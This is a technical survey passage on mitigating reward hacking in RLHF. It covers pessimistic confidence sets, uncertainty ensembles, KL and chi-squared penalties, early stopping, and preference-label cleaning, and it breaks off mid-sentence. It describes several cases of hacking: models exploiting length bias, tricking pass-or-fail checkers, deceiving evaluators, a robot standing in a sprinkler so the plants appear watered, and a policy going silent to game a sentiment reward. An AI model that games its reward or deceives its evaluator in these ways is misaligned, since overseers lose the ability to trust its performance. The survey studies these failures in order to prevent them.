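*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) makes the main theoretical case for pessimism in RLHF. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. In a language model, the features could be the inputs to the final layer.

The developer first fits the weights $\hat\theta$ to $n$ comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. She then computes the covariance of the feature differences between the compared responses:

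$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')\big)\big(\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')\big)^\top.$$

If the compared responses often differ in some feature, $\Sigma$ is large in that direction and the data determine the feature's weight well. The confidence set contains every $\theta$ for which

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le f^2,\qquad f\approx C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

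This leaves out a small regularization term, and $C$ depends on the range of the rewards. The set contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$. Each policy $\pi$ gets the lowest value that any $\theta$ in the set assigns to it:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta\cdot\phi_\pi-f\sqrt{\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi_\pi}.$$

Here $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, measured relative to a reference point. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, and without a reference point, uncertainty about that zero point could outweigh everything else. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

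Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest pessimistic value $\hat J$, and let $J$ be the true value. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\;\le\;2f\sqrt{\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi_\pi}.$$

The first step holds because the true weights lie in the confidence set, so a pessimistic value never exceeds the true one. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. The third adds the largest possible estimation error to the penalty.

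The first premise is that the true reward is in the model class, since otherwise it can't be in the confidence set. The second is that the data cover at least one good policy, since otherwise the last expression is large for every policy worth imitating. The data don't need to cover bad policies, which is the advantage over ordinary maximization. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons it uses. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

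Later guarantees depend on similar assumptions. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) allows nonlinear reward models but still assumes that the true reward is in the model class, which it describes as standard in the literature. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model under the true reward.

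### When the labels follow the wrong reward

The first premise claims both that some reward in the class explains the labels and that this reward is the one the designers want. Labels with a length bias can satisfy the first claim perfectly, because if length is one of the features, quality plus a length bonus is also a weighted sum of features.

Suppose the labels follow $r+b$, where $b$ is the undeserved credit. The proof still goes through, but for $r+b$ in place of $r$. Write $b(\pi)$ for the average undeserved credit of a policy's responses and $\varepsilon_n$ for the bound. Moving the bias terms to the right then gives

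$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon_n+b(\hat\pi)-b(\pi).$$

More comparisons shrink $\varepsilon_n$ but not the difference between the bias terms, so the confidence set tightens around the wrong reward until it excludes the true one. The guarantee then ensures only that the policy is nearly optimal for what the raters rewarded.

The other claim fails if no reward in the class explains the labels. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) handles a similar problem, in which the learner's class of environment models does not include the true one. It adds the misspecification error to the radius of the confidence set, and this error then appears in the final bound.

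Such a repair requires knowing the size of the misspecification, which can't be estimated from comparisons that share a bias. Widening the set would not remove a length bias from Zhu and colleagues' method either. A larger $f$ multiplies every policy's penalty by the same factor, so the largest penalties grow the most, and those fall on policies whose responses the data cover poorly, whether or not they are biased.

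### A familiar bias against an unfamiliar good answer

In this example, several reward models estimate the rewards for three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. The estimate for B includes a bias that all the reward models share. The estimates for A and C are uncertain because the data contain few responses like them.

| Response | True reward | Estimate | Deviation | Estimate minus deviation |
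|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

If only A and B are available, choosing by the mean reward selects A. Subtracting the deviation selects B instead, which loses 0.8 of true reward. When C is also available, choosing by the mean selects C, the worst of the three. Subtracting the deviation still selects B, which gains only 0.2 over C.

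Changing the penalty's strength doesn't help. With $k$ deviations subtracted, C scores highest for any $k$ below about 0.55, and B scores highest for any larger $k$. A, the best response, beats B only if $k$ is below 0.14 and beats C only if $k$ is above 1.25, so no value of $k$ selects it.

C's estimate is 1.25 deviations too high, which could easily happen by chance, while B's is seven deviations too high, which almost never would. The deviation measures how much the estimate would vary if the developer repeated the training on fresh data of the same kind, so it doesn't reflect B's bias, which would be there every time.

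To see when pessimism makes a bias worse, we can add a penalty to the selection model with quality $q$, bias $b$ and noise $n$. Let $s$ be the reported deviation of a response, and let best-of-K select on

$$q+b+n-ks.$$

Treat $s$ as normally distributed across responses and independent of quality. To isolate the effect on the bias, suppose also that $s$ is unrelated to the actual size of the noise. The winner's expected bias is then

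$$m_K\,\frac{V_b-k\,\mathrm{Cov}(b,s)}{\sqrt{V_q+V_b+V_n+k^2V_s-2k\,\mathrm{Cov}(b,s)}}.$$

The table uses best-of-100, $V_q=V_b=V_n=1$, $V_s=0.25$ and $k=2$. In the last column, the biased feature causes as much harm as the reward it adds ($c=1$).

| Correlation of bias with reported deviation | Quality | Bias | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.00 |
| +0.5 | 1.45 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
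| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.12 | 1.68 | −0.56 |

Pessimism therefore worsens a bias when the biased responses are well covered and reduces it when they are unusual. The calculation leaves out the protection against chance errors that a good uncertainty estimate would add in every row.

A preference for length is likely to fall in the harmful case. Almost any two summaries differ in length, so a large set of comparisons determines the weight of length precisely. Far fewer pairs depend on whether a summary gets an unusual fact right, so the reward for accuracy is more uncertain. The reward for a newly discovered exploit should also be more uncertain than the reward for length, because few responses in the data resemble the exploit. However, the ensemble's spread can be small even for an unfamiliar exploit if its members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models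 all came to favor lists far from their training data. A measure of distance from that data might have caught the error.

### How well estimated uncertainty tracks error

Pessimism also depends on a good uncertainty estimate, even when there is no bias. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. They fine-tuned ensembles of language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member had a freshly initialized final layer and, in most runs, was trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

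They trained a separate "oracle" model on all the human comparisons and labeled the ensembles' data with its predictions, so that they would know the correct answers. They then checked whether an ensemble's members disagreed more on pairs where its prediction was further from the oracle's.

Disagreement between ensemble members correlated only weakly with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in error. When Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which pairs to label, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen pairs. They suspect the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results a year later, with several pretrained models, fit that explanation.

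The ensembles' predicted probabilities matched how often human labelers preferred each summary, so poor calibration doesn't explain the low correlation. A well-calibrated reward model can still be biased. If raters tend to favor the longer of two equally good summaries, a model that predicts exactly how often they do so is perfectly calibrated to them but reproduces their bias. The oracle had learned from the same labelers, so any bias they had was counted as correct in this test.

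*RewardUQ* (2026) is a broader comparison of uncertainty estimates, covering ensembles of small output layers, ensembles of LoRA adapters, random dropout of internal units, and a Bayesian output layer. The reward models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and trained on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. The main metric adds credit for confident, correct predictions and subtracts it for confident, wrong ones.

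No method was consistently best. The starting model mattered more than the method, and methods that kept it frozen did much better if it was already a trained reward model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to the larger models' overconfidence. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear how the estimates behave once a policy moves away from the data. They also treated the test set's labels as correct.

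### Reward models and policies trained to be pessimistic

Some recent methods build the pessimism into training instead of computing a penalty afterwards. Xu and colleagues fine-tune an ordinary reward model $r$ to minimize

$$\big[V_r(\text{best-of-}K\text{ under }r)-V_r(\text{reference policy})\big]+w\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

where $V_r$ is the average score under $r$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the comparisons. Each step draws up to 64 summaries, finds the one that the reward model currently scores highest, and lowers its score relative to that of a reference summary. The loss term keeps the scores in line with the human comparisons.

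They then trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, with and without a KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether the policy's summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
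| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse that occurred when the policy freely optimized the ordinary reward model. It also let the policy move much further from its starting point without losing quality. But its best result was only 0.6 percentage points above that of the ordinary method with its KL penalty. Combining the pessimistic model with the KL penalty lowered performance by nearly 5 points, which directly measures the effect of excess pessimism.

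This training probably leaves in place a bias that the comparisons support. If longer summaries won more often in the comparisons, removing the reward for length would raise $\mathcal{L}$. Fine-tuning can lower a score without raising $\mathcal{L}$ much only if the comparisons barely constrain that score. Xu and colleagues' other experiment, on positive movie reviews, could not reveal a bias because the same language model produced the training labels and defined the true reward. Their policy scored 98.3% there, against 95.0% for the best alternative.

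Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In effect, a response's reward is how much more likely training has made it. Barla and colleagues developed a pessimistic version called PEPO, which splits the comparisons into disjoint parts and trains one policy on each. The combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it. The exact rule also adjusts for differences in scale between the policies.

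Suppose three policies give one response probabilities of 60%, 50% and 10%, and all of them give another response 30%. On average, the first response is more likely, at 40%, but the minimum rule makes the second three times as likely because the policies agree on it.

For problems with finitely many prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs the data to cover only one good policy, while ordinary DPO needs coverage of all policies. In their experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Training on disjoint data makes the policies' chance errors independent, including errors from mislabeled pairs. Ensembles trained on the same comparisons share the errors from mislabeled pairs. But if all the raters favor longer responses, every part of the data contains that preference, and the policies will agree on it.

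Disagreement between policies also increases the computation PEPO needs. PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so it needs more attempts on prompts where the policies tend to produce different responses.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a method based on distance from the data, which they call caution. They train a small network on typical responses from the policy to predict a reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it trained on, so they use its squared error to measure how unfamiliar a response is, and subtract a multiple of that error from the reward in best-of-K.

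The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains other kinds of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answer with $K=512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
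| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% at a smaller K, then declined as K increased. The penalty removed most of the decline. As the penalty's weight increased from zero to the point where it replaced the reward, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.0% at a weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8%.

Here, pessimism reduces a systematic error. The reward model favored wordy answers whether or not they were correct. It ranked one wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th, probably because the answer didn't follow the required format. The answers that benefited from the bias were unfamiliar, as in the table row with a correlation of +0.5.

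On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward was so misleading that ignoring it and choosing the most familiar response worked best. That choice resembles a majority vote, and succeeds when the policy's typical answer is right. It would not catch a mistake the policy makes routinely, and it would lower the score of a correct solution that took an unusual route.

Results also depend on the estimator's design. When the small network predicted the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% at $K=512$. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but led to worse answer selection, because they also predicted unfamiliar features well.

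Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a related penalty during reinforcement learning. Their reward model compresses each response into a small set of features meant to keep only what predicts human preference. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers in these features. The method penalizes a response by its Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses, which is distance relative to how much those responses usually vary in each direction. This penalty has the same form as the square root in Zhu and colleagues' bound, and Miao and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to pessimism.

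This finding is good evidence that many hacks are unusual enough for such a penalty to work. But it covers only hacks that GPT-4 could recognize. A bias already common in the starting policy's responses would not produce outliers, and neither would a false claim in an otherwise ordinary answer.

### Few tests with a deliberately wrong reward

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) deliberately planted a misleading reward, which few experiments do. A simulated agent moved around a grid where the goal was worth 10 points and trap squares were worth 4, although the designers wanted it to avoid the traps. The method divided the estimated value of each action by a factor that grew with disagreement among five value estimates and among three simulated annotators.

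On the largest grid, the agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6% fewer than the 4,290 times for a standard algorithm. Its average reward was 1.2, compared with 166. Singha describes the low reward as intentional, since the agent gives up the traps' points. But 2.7 trap visits per episode would alone bring in about 11 points, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent lost points elsewhere and seldom reached the goal. The experiment shows that heavy discounting can keep a policy away from a bad reward, but it provides little evidence that the policy then does the intended task, since an agent that never moved would also avoid every trap.

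Singha also states the assumption the method depends on: the expected gap between proxy and true reward is no larger than some increasing function of the uncertainty. Response B violates this assumption, with an error of 0.7 and a deviation of only 0.1. A trap that all the annotators and value estimates confidently overrated would also violate it.

None of the language-model experiments described here added a known bias to the preference labels and then compared pessimistic with ordinary training. A direct test would add a length bonus to the labels, vary how common long responses are in the comparisons, and measure the true reward at equal distances from the starting policy. For now, the claim that pessimism strengthens a bias well covered by the comparisons rests on the derivation. The evidence that it reduces an unfamiliar bias comes mainly from experiments on selecting among answers to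 reasoning problems.

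## Keeping the policy close to where it started

A distance penalty lowers the policy's reward for any departure from the starting policy, so unlike an uncertainty penalty, it doesn't need an estimate of where the reward model is likely to be wrong. It limits the harm from noise, bias and manipulation, because each can do more damage the further the policy optimizes the proxy reward. But it doesn't correct any of them, and it also limits gains in quality.

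### The same exponential for every error

Under a KL penalty, the best policy reweights the starting policy's responses exponentially by their reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1 and setting the derivative of the penalized objective with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero:

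$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The factor for undeserved credit exceeds 1 at every finite $\beta$, so no penalty of this kind stops the policy from favoring a bias. Suppose one in every 1,000 responses from the starting policy contains an exploit and scores 0.5 higher than the others, which all score the same.

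| β | Factor on the odds | Share of responses with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% |

A response that earned its extra 0.5 through better work would get the same factor. In the selection model with quality $q$, bias $b$ and noise $n$, the penalized optimum raises the average of each part by its variance divided by $\beta$. The true reward changes by $(V_q-cV_b)/\beta$, and the KL divergence is $D=(V_q+V_b+V_n)/(2\beta^2)$. Together these give

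$$\mathbb{E}[u]=\sqrt{2D}\;\frac{V_q-cV_b}{\sqrt{V_q+V_b+V_n}}.$$

This is the best-of-K formula with $\sqrt{2D}$ in place of $m_K$. The penalty determines the amount of optimization but not how it divides between quality and bias. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves more generally that the reward can rise by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt D$ if its tails under the starting policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

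Whether removing noise strengthens selection for the bias depends on whether the developer fixes $\beta$ or the divergence. At a fixed $\beta$, removing noise lowers the divergence and leaves the true reward unchanged, because $(V_q-cV_b)/\beta$ doesn't depend on the noise variance. But developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Removing noise then strengthens selection for the bias, as it does with a fixed K.

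Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of several strengths. The gold score depended only on how far a policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only made the score settle earlier. At the same distance, a penalty gave a higher proxy score but no measurable gain in the gold score, so a developer who watched only the proxy and the distance would have seen an improvement that did not appear in the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be sensitive to training settings.

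### A huge error at almost no distance

The cap on the proxy reward disappears if the reward has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

Their construction is simple. Take the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold $t$, raise their total probability to $c/t$, and scale down the rest. These responses now contribute at least $c$ to the average, because each is worth more than $t$. If their starting share was $\bar F(t)$, the KL divergence is about

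$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

If $\bar F(t)=1/t^3$ and $c=10$, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 in every row below. The last column gives the chi-squared divergence, a different measure of distance.

| Threshold | Starting share | New share | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
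| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

Raising the threshold further makes the KL divergence arbitrarily small, and raising $c$ makes the proxy reward arbitrarily large. If the true reward has a light tail, it can hardly rise at such a small divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that optimization fails to improve the true reward, though the true reward need not fall below its starting level.

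With a normal tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows like $t^2/2$, so the construction fails because its KL divergence from the starting policy rises with the threshold. If the error is also independent of the true reward, the closed form factors into $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and the policy's true rewards have the same distribution as they would under a perfect reward with the same $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected true reward then grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided that $V$ has no upper bound.

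Assuming that the error is independent of the true reward is a strong assumption, and a harmful bias violates it. A feature that raises the measured reward while lowering quality makes the error large where the true reward is low. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails.

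The study examined one reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The study also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13, far less than it could gain by ordinary selection. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it could have missed a rare, enormous error.

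Catastrophic Goodhart can't occur when the reward is bounded, as it is with a checker that returns only 0 or 1. But a policy trained with such a checker can still collapse. The "python" collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments needed only a reward of 1 for wrong answers that the policy could easily produce.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in each response's probability:

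$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

When a response becomes 1,000 times as common, each occurrence adds about 7 to the KL divergence but about 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence. The last two columns of the table therefore move in opposite directions. If the error has a finite standard deviation $\sigma$ under the starting policy, its average can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a cap on chi-squared prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

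*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this idea. A reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the starting policy. By this definition, the reward in the selection model with $c=2$ was not a proxy, because its correlation with the true reward was −0.18.

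Their main bound has a short proof. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, and write the proxy as

$$\tilde R=\rho R+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;e,$$

where $e$ is uncorrelated with the true reward $R$ and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy $\pi$ can change the average of $e$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Therefore

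$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With $\rho=0.8$ and $\chi^2=1$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of half a standard deviation, but a proxy gain of 0.6 standard deviations or less does not guarantee any true gain. The proof makes no assumption about where $e$ comes from, so it applies equally to noise, bias and manipulation.

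The developer needs to know $\rho$, which requires measuring the true reward. An ordinary sample can give a misleading estimate because it can miss rare exploits. For example, an exploit that appears once in a million responses and earns an undeserved 1,000 points adds about 1 to the proxy's variance, but a sample of a few hundred responses would almost certainly miss it.

For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states a policy reaches and the actions it takes there, instead of to its choice in each state. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to the starting policy's, but patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that writes a single response.

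They tested both versions on five tasks. The traffic proxy was average speed, which the policy raised by blocking on-ramps so that cars on the highway moved freely. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of decisions, and the insulin proxy put too much weight on the drug's price. The chatbot task used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the last task, a robot watering tomatoes also earned reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appeared watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

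| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on choices | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Much of the improvement came from penalizing states rather than from using chi-squared. A KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9 in the insulin task, nearly as good as chi-squared. For the chatbot, the difference between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the variation between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at its best penalty strength, which a developer could identify only by measuring the true reward.

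Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply a chi-squared penalty when selecting among finished responses, without training the policy. With half the chi-squared divergence as the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\Big\{0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. Their algorithm draws $N$ responses, chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1, and then accepts a response with probability proportional to its weight. Scores now affect the odds linearly. At $\beta=0.05$, the exploit that reached 96% under the KL penalty would reach only about 1.1%. (The two objectives use $\beta$ on different scales, but no choice of scale makes linear growth exponential.) A rare, excellent answer would be held back just as much.

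Their guarantee depends on $\varepsilon^2$, the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's responses, and on a coverage number $C$, which is small if the starting policy often produces good responses. Up to a constant, the method loses at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ compared with a good policy, however many responses it draws. The corresponding bound for best-of-K contains a term $\sqrt{K\varepsilon^2}$, which grows with K. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), with some of the same authors, shows that in some cases no value of $\beta$ gives a KL penalty the better guarantee.

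Huang and colleagues also prove that no method with access only to this reward model and this starting policy can guarantee a loss below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. A shared bias keeps $\varepsilon^2$ above zero however many comparisons the developer collects, so no choice of penalty removes the resulting loss.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a small model, Phi-3-Mini, answered school mathematics problems. With a weak reward model, picking the best of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest of the four reward models, picking the best answer raised accuracy slightly more than the chi-squared method did, by 13.1% compared with 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, even though the researchers used the best $\beta$ in each case.

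### Early stopping

A developer can also limit the distance by ending training early. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy reward usually keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues, who treat rewards as directions in a space of behaviors, derived a rule for when to stop training. The rule requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times the proxy's magnitude, because beyond that point some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy would fall. In their small simulated worlds, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it can stop training while the true reward is still rising. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger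 than $\theta$, and estimating the angle requires some access to the true reward, for instance through expert judgments.

*EvalStop* (2026) proposes a more practical signal, the policy's score on separate evaluations during training. In simulated training jobs, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimizing, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Nobody has yet validated it on real training runs. The evaluations' errors also need to differ from the reward's. If the raters behind the evaluations and those behind the reward favor long answers equally, or believe the same false claim, both scores will rise together and training will continue.

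### When the starting policy already has the habit

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. A strong penalty corresponds to weak evidence, so the policy largely keeps its original behavior, whether good or bad.

Suppose the starting policy makes false claims in 30% of its summaries, and the developers replace the evaluator with one that detects these claims and deducts 0.5. The optimal policy then makes false claims in 0.3% of summaries at $\beta=0.1$, but in 14% at $\beta=0.5$. The stronger penalty for departing from the starting policy would have kept a new exploit rare, but it also limits how much the new evaluator can reduce an existing one.

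*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a KL penalty skews the balance between responses toward the starting policy, even when the reward model predicts preferences perfectly. If raters prefer one of two answers 60% of the time but the starting policy gives it only 10% of the time, the optimal policy under a KL weight of $\beta=1$ gives it 14% of the time. Replacing KL with another divergence of the same family does not remove this distortion, and early stopping only reduces it.

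With a pass-or-fail checker, the penalty exactly preserves the starting policy's ratio of correct answers to wrong answers that pass. Both earn a reward of 1, so both are weighted by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. If the starting policy solves a problem correctly 20% of the time and tricks the checker 5% of the time, four fifths of the optimal policy's passing answers will be correct at any $\beta$. Without a penalty, every mix of passing answers is optimal, and the details of training determine which one the policy reaches.

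*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports one setting where a penalty for moving away from the starting policy did harm, and another where staying close to it would have been far better. In the first, training without the penalty reduced hacking below its share in the starting mix. Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In the second, also without a penalty, hacking grew from 5% of passing answers to all of them, and accuracy fell to zero.

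The alternative is to clean up the starting policy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed all examples of hacking from the data used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Hacking stayed near zero throughout. This approach requires a reliable way to recognize hacking, but the check only has to be run once, on a fixed dataset.

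Even a starting policy that imitates trustworthy people can allow behavior they would never show. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that an imitator can't be sure what those people would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions they would avoid. It gives the most to simple behaviors, because it has the least reason to rule them out. They prove that, after an unprecedented event, a policy can nearly maximize reward while its KL divergence from an idealized imitator stays within a bound. That bound depends on how simple the event and the goal are, but not on the amount of training data.

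In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The whole conversation had a KL budget of 10 or 20. A budget of 10 is enough to make an event certain when its starting probability is about 1 in 22,000. The policy used much of the budget early to establish a pattern of saying nothing. Staying silent after that used little more of the budget and earned a safe, neutral score. GPT-3.5 rated the starting policy's conversations better than the trained policy's 85% of the time with a budget of 10 and 89% with a budget of 20. In longer conversations with the same budgets, silence was at least as common even though the divergence per token was lower, so developers should monitor the total divergence.

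### Verdicts on noise, bias and manipulation

When the reward is noisy, a KL penalty does not change the true reward achieved at a given distance from the starting policy. It helps in practice by keeping the policy from moving too far, but it can also hide a loss in true reward by raising only the proxy score. A chi-squared penalty carries over better to random errors that are rare and large, because it penalizes rare responses heavily.

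How well the penalties counter bias depends on how often the starting policy produces the biased responses. A preference for length affects nearly every comparison between summaries, and neither penalty distinguishes length from quality. The penalties, especially chi-squared, work better against an exploit that the starting policy rarely produces.

Whether staying close to the starting policy prevents manipulation depends on how that policy already behaves. When the tomato robot stood at the sprinkler, the plants only appeared watered, which is a simple case of manipulation. The chi-squared penalty prevented most of the damage because the starting policy seldom stood there. If the starting policy already deceives its evaluator, the penalty does not discourage the deception and makes it harder to remove, even after developers have corrected the reward.

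## Relabeling, filtering and majority votes on preference data

Developers can try to correct a wrong reward by cleaning the preference labels before they train a reward model. They find suspect labels by collecting several votes on each comparison or by using a trained model, then change, drop or down-weight them. Most of these methods treat a label as a probable mistake if it disagrees with other labels on similar comparisons. That works when errors are scattered and less common than correct answers. If most raters share a bias, the dissenting labels are the correct ones, and cleaning removes the evidence against the bias.

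### How developers clean labels

The simplest method is to ask several raters about each pair and keep the majority's choice.

Developers who have only one label per pair can train a reward model on the data and look for labels to which it assigns a low probability. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of $p$, the loss for that label is $-\log p$, which is 0.1 for $p=0.9$ and 2.3 for $p=0.1$. A filter drops the labels with the highest losses, and a relabeling method flips them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter called SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the reward model's scores for responses of similar meaning and leaves out a preset share of the data where the label and scores match worst. The paper proves a bound on the reward model's error, but only for the data that the filter keeps.

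Label smoothing changes every label a little. Let $h$ be the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response, so that the usual loss is $L(h)=-\log\sigma(h)$. Smoothing replaces it with

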